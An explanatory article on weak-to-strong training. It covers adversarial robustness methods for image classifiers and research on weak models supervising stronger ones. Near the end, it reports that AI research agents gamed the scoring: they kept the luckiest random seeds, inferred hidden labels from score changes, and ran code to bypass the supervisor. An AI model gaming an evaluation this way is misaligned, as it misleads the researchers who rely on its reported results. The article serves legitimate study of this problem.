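# Weak-to-strong guidance: training a stronger model under a weaker one, and its use in making image classifiers robust

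## Background: training one model from another, and adversarial examples

Weak-to-strong guidance means training a capable model on signals from a model that is smaller, less accurate or less robust. It has two main uses. The first is as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In December 2023, the AI company OpenAI published experiments of this kind, in which small language models supervised large ones. The second use is making image classifiers more robust. In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small classifier (the guide model) beside a large one (the target model) so that the large one would better resist adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to cause a wrong answer. Some later papers on robust image classifiers also use the phrase "weak-to-strong".

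### Classifiers, datasets and networks

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values and puts out one raw score per class. These scores are its logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits (2, 1, −1). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit, here cat. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the same answer but pushes the probabilities very close to 1 and 0, which matters for attacks.

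The image experiments mostly use three small datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, each with 500 training and 50 validation images. Cui and colleagues shrank these images to 32 by 32 pixels.

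Two networks come up repeatedly, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 (WRN-34-10). Both are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The 18 and 34 are the numbers of layers, and the 10 means the layers are ten times as wide as in the basic design. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and WRN-34-10 has about 46 million, counting the weights layer by layer. Cui and colleagues used ResNet-18 as the guide and WRN-34-10 as the target, so their guide is about a quarter of the target's size.

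### Three losses

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Cross-entropy compares the output with the true class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$$

For the cat photograph above, the loss is −log 0.705 = 0.349 (natural logarithm). If the photograph had shown a dog, the same output would have given a loss of 1.349.

Mean squared error and KL divergence compare one set of outputs with another. Say that a second network, given the same photograph, produces the logits (1, 1.5, −0.5). Its probabilities are 0.348, 0.574 and 0.078, so it answers "dog". The mean squared error between the two sets of logits is

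$$\mathrm{MSE}(z, z') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (z_k - z'_k)^2 = \frac{1 + 0.25 + 0.25}{3} = 0.5$$

and the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the two sets of probabilities is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p'_k} \approx 0.264$$

KL is zero when the probabilities agree. It is not symmetric: with the two networks swapped it comes to 0.272.

Matching logits is a stricter target than matching probabilities. Adding 3 to each of the second network's logits doesn't change its probabilities, so the KL divergence stays at 0.264, but the mean squared error between the two networks' logits rises from 0.5 to 9.5.

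### Knowledge distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from a teacher network's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). One first trains the teacher, then trains the student to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on a set of inputs. These inputs don't need labels, since the teacher's outputs can serve as labels.

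Training on the teacher's probabilities can work better than training on labels because the probabilities contain more information. A label identifies an image only as a cat, while the probabilities also show that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. If two classes both get high probability, the image probably lies close to the boundary between them, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out.

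Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, which hides most of this. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divide the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 changes a teacher's output from (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) to (0.64, 0.22, 0.14). The student trains at the same temperature and uses $T = 1$ afterwards. Where true labels exist, the student's loss is usually a weighted sum of cross-entropy with the labels and a term that penalizes differences from the teacher's output.

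The teacher is usually the larger model, because the usual purpose is to train a small model that works nearly as well as a large one, but the procedure doesn't require this. In "born-again" training, a variant from 2018, the teacher and student have the same architecture, and the student can still outperform the teacher. Weak-to-strong guidance goes further by using the smaller or less accurate model as the teacher.

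### Adversarial examples

For an image $x$ that a network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is an altered image $x'$ that stays within a fixed distance of $x$ but that the network misclassifies. The usual limit on the CIFAR datasets is $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, this means no value may change by more than about 0.031, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

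Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to show how such small changes can change a model's answer. For example, a linear classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image by a weight, add up the products, and answer "cat" if the sum is positive and "truck" if it is negative. If every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, a photograph of a cat might score +1.5. An attacker could then lower each number by 8/255 where its weight is positive and raise it by 8/255 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the sum by only about 0.0006, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 1.93. The score drops to −0.43 and the classifier answers "truck". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.035.

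In general the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image even if the change to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though with a much larger limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel.

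They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, being too close to linear, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum of many small pushes is still a useful picture, but it probably does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

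### PGD, step by step

For a deep network the attacker has no single list of weights to push against, and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead: for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

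1. Start from a random point within the limit around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small amount $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has gone more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Steps 2 to 4 in one line are

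$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the clipping. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, which may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, steps of 2 bring it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the clipping cuts to 108. PGD-20 means twenty such steps. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradients, so this is a "white-box" attack.

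### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Because the weights keep changing, every batch needs new attacks, which typically makes the procedure more than ten times slower than normal training.

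A network's robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, using one-step attacks. At a limit of 8 brightness steps, it classified 74.5% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 3.0% under its many-step version. Mądry and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Their wide network had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it got right) of 87.3% and a robust accuracy (the share it still got right under attack) of 45.8% against PGD-20. For comparison, Cui and colleagues report 95.80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for a WRN-34-10 with no defence.

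Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be bigger to be robust than to be accurate on clean images. When they trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image, although the same networks learned well from clean images.

### TRADES and the cost in clean accuracy

The fall from about 95% to 87% on clean images is typical. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary, so that an attacker can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

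$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's vector of output probabilities. The first term uses only clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and attacked images, regardless of the true label. For example, suppose the network's logits are (2, 1, −1) on the clean cat photograph and (1, 1.5, −0.5) on the attacked one. With $\beta = 6$, a common setting, the loss is 0.349 + 6 × 0.264 = 1.93, mostly from the second term.

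Raising $\beta$ buys robustness with clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The exchange gets worse as it goes on: the last step costs 2.1 points of clean accuracy for about one point of robustness.

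Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate in strips of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that learns the strips makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker can always fool it by moving a point into a neighboring strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time whether or not it is attacked, so it is the more robust of the two. This example shows that the conflict can exist, but not that it is large for photographs of cats and trucks. On the easier MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, varying $\beta$ over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

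*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that adversarial training also made networks perform worse on most test sets with natural changes, such as unusual viewpoints or drawings in place of photographs.

### Why AutoAttack is preferred to PGD

Robust accuracy depends on the attack, because a network looks more robust than it is when the attack misses an adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a badly chosen one leaves the attack stuck. Its cross-entropy loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the cat logits above by 100 doesn't change the answer, but it makes the probability of "cat" equal 1 to within the computer's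 rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in.

An attack that only maximizes cross-entropy loss can also rank an image that the network still classifies correctly above one that fools it. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two attacked versions of one image. In the first, the true class gets a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.196, but no other class gets more than 20%, so the network is still right. In the second, the true class gets 35%, for a lower loss of 1.057, but a wrong class gets 57%, so the attack succeeds.

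Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, which rescaling the logits does not change. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. For the WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, Cui and colleagues report 56.61% under PGD-20 and 52.64% under AutoAttack. This four-point gap is larger than many of the improvements reported in this field, so PGD figures should not be compared with AutoAttack figures. AutoAttack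 figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower them further, and Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test.

### Robust overfitting and adversarial weight perturbation

Training for longer seldom hurts in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robustness on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

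The finding was awkward for the field. Simply stopping plain adversarial training at its best point matched the 56.6% that TRADES had reported, and TRADES itself fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let it run on. Much of what had looked like better methods was better stopping. (They picked the stopping point for this comparison on the test set, as TRADES had, which flatters both numbers a little.)

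Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the problem directly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) starts from a ResNet-18 variant that, after 200 passes through the data, was 84% robust on training images and 43% on test images. The gap went along with sharpness: in networks with a large gap, small changes to the weights raised the loss steeply. AWP therefore adds a second attacker, who may alter the weights:

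$$\min_w \max_{v} \rho(w + v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\| \text{ for each layer } l$$

Here $\rho$ is the adversarial training loss, $w$ the weights and $v$ the change to them, which in each layer may be at most a small fraction $\gamma$ (typically 0.005) of the size of that layer's weights. Each training step first builds attacked images with PGD, then shifts the weights by $v$ in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch. It computes the ordinary weight update at that shifted point, applies it, and then subtracts $v$. Random shifts of the same size do almost nothing. The method adds about 8% to training time.

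With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% for plain adversarial training, and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. It can be combined with almost any adversarial training method and is still in use. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models that link images and text, describes it in the same form.

The baseline in those experiments, plain adversarial training, scored 56.10% under PGD-20. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% three years earlier for the same method and a network of the same design. Longer training, a different schedule and picking the best checkpoint can apparently add ten points, several times what AWP adds. A gain over a published baseline therefore means little unless the researchers retrained that baseline as carefully as they trained their own method.

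## Weak-to-strong generalisation: definition, measure and first results

Companies train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. If a model more capable than people wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether it was safe to run. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how a capable model turns out when its supervisor knows less than it does. In their experiments at OpenAI, small language models stand in for the human supervisors.

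The outcome was hard to predict. Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so the student might become only as good as the supervisor. But a large pretrained model already contains a lot of knowledge about most tasks, and even flawed labels might be enough to draw it out.

### The procedure and the measure

Each experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. Use it to label examples it has not trained on.
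2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half. The supervisor trained on the first half and labelled the second, giving probabilities ("70% yes") instead of single answers. The split matters because a model usually labels its own training examples more accurately than new ones. Without it, the student would get more accurate labels than the supervisor can provide for new examples.

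The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

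PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, so when that gap is small, a small change in the student's score changes PGR a lot. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a one-billion-parameter model label the sentiment of Amazon reviews for an eight-billion-parameter one. The supervisor scored 69.74% and the ceiling was 71.33%, a gap of 1.59 points. A gain of half a point over the supervisor gave a PGR of 31%, and a loss of three and a half points gave −218%.

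Step 3 and the scoring both need true labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times while developing them. To limit the effect of this, they kept GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### Plain training on three kinds of task

The models were language models built like GPT-4, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Burns and colleagues first tried plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. In nearly every combination of task, supervisor and student, the student did better than its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

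The first set of tasks was 22 public language datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores 50%. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several questions of the form "is this answer correct?" On these tasks, PGR rose with the sizes of both the supervisor and the student. It was above 20% even when the smallest supervisors trained students many orders of magnitude larger, and often above 50% for the largest students.

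The results on chess puzzles were different. Given the moves of a game so far, the models had to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. The PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some students did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the weak labels apparently made these models worse at something they could already do.

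The third task was reward modelling, which is part of RLHF. Given two answers to the same request, a reward model predicts which one a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues used the private comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Making the student larger did not help. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to how companies supervise their models, so Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF on its own would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

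### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues then tried to stop the student from copying mistakes. Their most successful method adds a second term to the loss, which strengthens the student's own answers even where they contradict the supervisor:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability for "yes" and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The last term, $\hat f_t(x)$, is the student's own answer rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. Training with this formula is equivalent to training on a single blended label, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

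Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0$ the blended label is 0.3, which pulls the student towards "no". With $\alpha = 0.75$ it is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident in it. The label is above 0.5 when $\alpha$ is above about 0.29.

The student needs to learn the task before its own answers are given any weight, so $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Reinforcing its own answers could make the student drift towards predicting "yes" for everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues reset $t$ for every batch so that exactly half of the examples count as "yes". This requires knowing roughly how common each answer is and is only practical with a few classes.

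With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 model) came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. But the method did slightly worse than plain training for small students. It also helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels.

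### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

On chess, PGR was high across small size gaps and low across large ones, so it might help to cross a large gap in several small steps. Bootstrapping does this by having the smallest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next, and so on. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student and used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. With plain training, accuracy had levelled off as the student grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. On the language tasks, where a large gap had done no harm, early tests of bootstrapping showed only small gains, and on reward modelling they showed none.

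In generative fine-tuning for reward modelling, the student trains to predict the text of the conversations in the dataset before it learns from any weak labels. It sees both good and bad answers, but not which ones people preferred. This is meant to make the relevant features of the text more prominent inside the model. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. One weakness is that some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned useful information from them that the weak supervisor didn't have.

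Burns and colleagues tried many other methods that helped little or not at all. Several were standard ways to keep a model from fitting its labels too closely, including heavier weight decay, dropout, averaging the weights over training and restricting weight updates to low rank. They also trained only on the 5% to 20% of examples where the supervisor was most confident, which helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. They did not tune these methods carefully, and filtering examples in particular has since worked much better.

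### How much the student copies

A student trained on unlimited data would learn to predict the supervisor's labels perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The student was learning the general pattern of the supervisor's mistakes, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises examples it has seen many times.

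To estimate how much performance was lost, they stopped training at the point where the model did best on the true labels, which would be cheating in a real application. This added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling. On the language tasks it added about 15 points compared with the end of training, and about 10 compared with stopping according to the weak labels.

They also counted how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that got every question right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on 70% of questions, so any agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means the two share some mistakes. With plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In the best cases with this loss, the student matched the true labels more often than the labels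 it had trained on.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. One possible explanation is that a small model's mistakes are hard for a much larger one to predict, at least from a limited number of examples.

Two further experiments fit that explanation. In the first, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor easy to copy by adding a sentence to every question that gave its answer ("I think this is correct", for example). Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In the second, they replaced a supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones. The student was then much more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn, so the kind of mistakes can matter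 as much as their number.

Training on weak labels can also make the right answers easier to read from the student's internal activations, even where its own output is still wrong. On a subset of the language tasks, full fine-tuning of the large model on true labels gave 82% accuracy on average. Training only a linear classifier on true labels, on top of the unchanged large model, gave 72%. This rose to 78% when the large model was first trained on weak labels.

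### AlexNet supervising DINO

In the language experiments, the student's knowledge may have been unusually easy to recover, because the text that a large language model trains on probably contains questions much like those in the tests, along with their answers. Burns and colleagues tested this objection with images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels. They used AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs to train a linear classifier on top of each unchanged DINO network, then tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

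| Student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so the effect does not depend on having seen labelled examples in pretraining. The stronger student, ViT-B/8, has higher accuracy but lower PGR. Its ceiling is 11 points higher than the other student's, but its accuracy after training on weak labels is only 3.5 points higher.

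### An adaptive confidence loss for images

The confidence loss uses the same weight $\alpha$ for every example, and someone has to choose it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight $\beta(x)$ that the loss computes for each image:

$$\beta(x) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))}}{e^{\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))} + e^{\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f_w(x))}}$$

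Here $\hat f(x)$ is the student's top class and $\hat f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The student's own answer gets weight $\beta$ and the supervisor's output gets $1-\beta$. The stated aim is for the student to rely on its own answer when it is confident and on the supervisor otherwise.

The printed formula doesn't do this. Since cross-entropy is a negative logarithm, the formula simplifies to

$$\beta = \frac{p_w}{p_w + p_{\max}}$$

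where $p_{\max}$ is the student's probability for its own top class and $p_w$ its probability for the supervisor's. Since $p_w$ can't be larger than $p_{\max}$, $\beta$ never exceeds 0.5. Take the student that gives cat, dog and truck the probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the supervisor also answers "cat", $\beta$ is 0.5. If it answers "dog", $\beta$ is 0.27, and if it answers "truck", which the student considers very unlikely, $\beta$ is only 0.05. The more firmly the student disagrees, the more weight the supervisor gets. With the two terms on top swapped, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.95, as the description requires. Either the formula contains a misprint, or the loss works for some reason other than the one given.

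It did work in their tests, by modest amounts. When the student learned only from the supervisor's outputs, Guo and colleagues measured these accuracies (the first two rows are for CIFAR-100, the last for ImageNet):

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Plain distillation | Confidence loss | Adaptive loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32×4 | 72.40% | 77.92% | 78.25% | 78.48% | 79.90% |
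| MobileNet-V2, ResNet-50 | 66.85% | 73.32% | 74.48% | 74.67% | 80.43% |
| ResNet-50, ViT-B | 80.36% | 82.32% | 82.38% | 82.51% | 83.53% |

Plain distillation has a PGR of 74%, 48% and 62% in the three rows, and the adaptive loss raises it to 81%, 58% and 68%. These figures may overstate how well all the methods work, because Guo and colleagues largely follow the set-ups of conventional distillation, in which supervisor and student train on the same images. The supervisor's labels for those images are more accurate than its test score suggests.

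Guo and colleagues also trained students on true labels and the supervisor's outputs together. This differs from the question Burns and colleagues asked, because the student no longer depends on the supervisor, but it is how small guide models are usually used to help train robust classifiers. On CIFAR-100, students trained with the adaptive loss were between 0.55 and 2.06 points more accurate than students trained on true labels alone. For instance, a ResNet-20 with 68.93% accuracy helped raise a ResNet-56 from 72.94% to 74.17%. Plain distillation achieved most of that gain, reaching 73.81%. But it could lower accuracy when the supervisor was much weaker than its student. With MobileNet-V2 as supervisor, plain distillation lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%, whereas the adaptive loss raised it to 80.98%.

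Jeon and colleagues later ran these methods on AlexNet and DINO ViT-B/8, averaging over ten runs. The original confidence loss recovered 68% of the gap and the adaptive one 66%, so they did not reproduce the adaptive version's advantage. The best result, 70%, came from a method that uses seven weak supervisors. Plain training recovered about 61%, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported 41.5% for the same two models. Jeon and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and training length, which probably explains much of the difference. Better tuning of the simplest method may have helped more than all the improvements to it.

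### Filtering the weak labels

The figures from 2023 and 2024 are well out of date. In 2026, weak supervision recovers nearly all the performance that true labels would give on several language tasks.

One approach is to discard unreliable labels, which Burns and colleagues had tried to identify using the supervisor's own confidence. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network to predict whether an answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of the answer. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right. The small network needs some true labels, but they can come from a different dataset of the same kind. For general-knowledge questions, they trained it on one large set of multiple-choice questions and used it on five others.

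Their results also expose a flaw in PGR. In one experiment, OLMo2-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, supervised its 13-billion-parameter sibling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure "recovery" from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy. The PGR column here follows from their accuracies:

| | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
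| Supervisor | 43.1% | 0% | – |
| Student before any training | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Student, unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Student, filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Student, true labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Plain training gives a PGR of 83%, but the untrained student already has a PGR of 81%, so training adds less than one point of accuracy. The student's starting accuracy matters a lot for capable models and less for small ones, which often can't do a task at all without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues found that, for their largest models, putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many language tasks. A modern student's PGR means little unless the researchers also report its starting accuracy.

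Filtering still does very well by the stricter measure. In five of eight model pairs, students trained on filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels, and in one pair they were better. On competition mathematics, where the weakest supervisor solved about 4% of the problems, filtered labels gave a recovery of 89% to 93%, though unfiltered labels already gave 73% to 85%.

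On chess puzzles, training on the filtered labels sometimes works better than training on true ones. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 44.1% accuracy with filtered labels from a supervisor that solved 6.9% of the puzzles, and 39.9% with true labels on the same number of puzzles. The gain came mostly from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the true ones, accuracy was 43.6%. The filter favours easier puzzles, but difficulty alone can't explain the gain, because random puzzles of matching difficulty did not help the larger students. The "ceiling" in these experiments is the result of training on true labels for randomly selected examples, so a better selection can exceed it.

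Bootstrapping also helped. When each student trained on filtered labels supervised the next larger model, the final student reached 48.2%. But the method is not reliable everywhere. With OLMo2 models on the same chess puzzles, the largest student reached 41.5% when trained on filtered labels and 54.5% when trained on true ones.

### AI agents searching for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem as AI agents. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which had a PGR of 0.23. The agents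 reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000, though they worked more hours than the humans, about 800 in total.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, works as follows:

1. Put each question to the untrained student through several prompts, with the two answers in both orders, and combine the results into a first guess.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is right on questions like this one, judging by its confidence and by whether it agrees with the student.
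3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule into a probability for each answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, replace the first guess with the trained student's predictions, and repeat.

For example, suppose the untrained student gives answer A a 70% chance of being the better one, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, the chance that A is better is 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%, so the training label still favours A. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the chance falls to 37% and the label switches to B.

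The figure of 0.97 needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was no longer independent. They also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had foreseen. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the true label from the change in score. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, bypassing the supervisor and the student.

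Results on new tasks are better evidence, and they are mixed. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the untrained student's guesses were much worse. They also tried the method described above on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the large model's preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

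### Doing without weak labels

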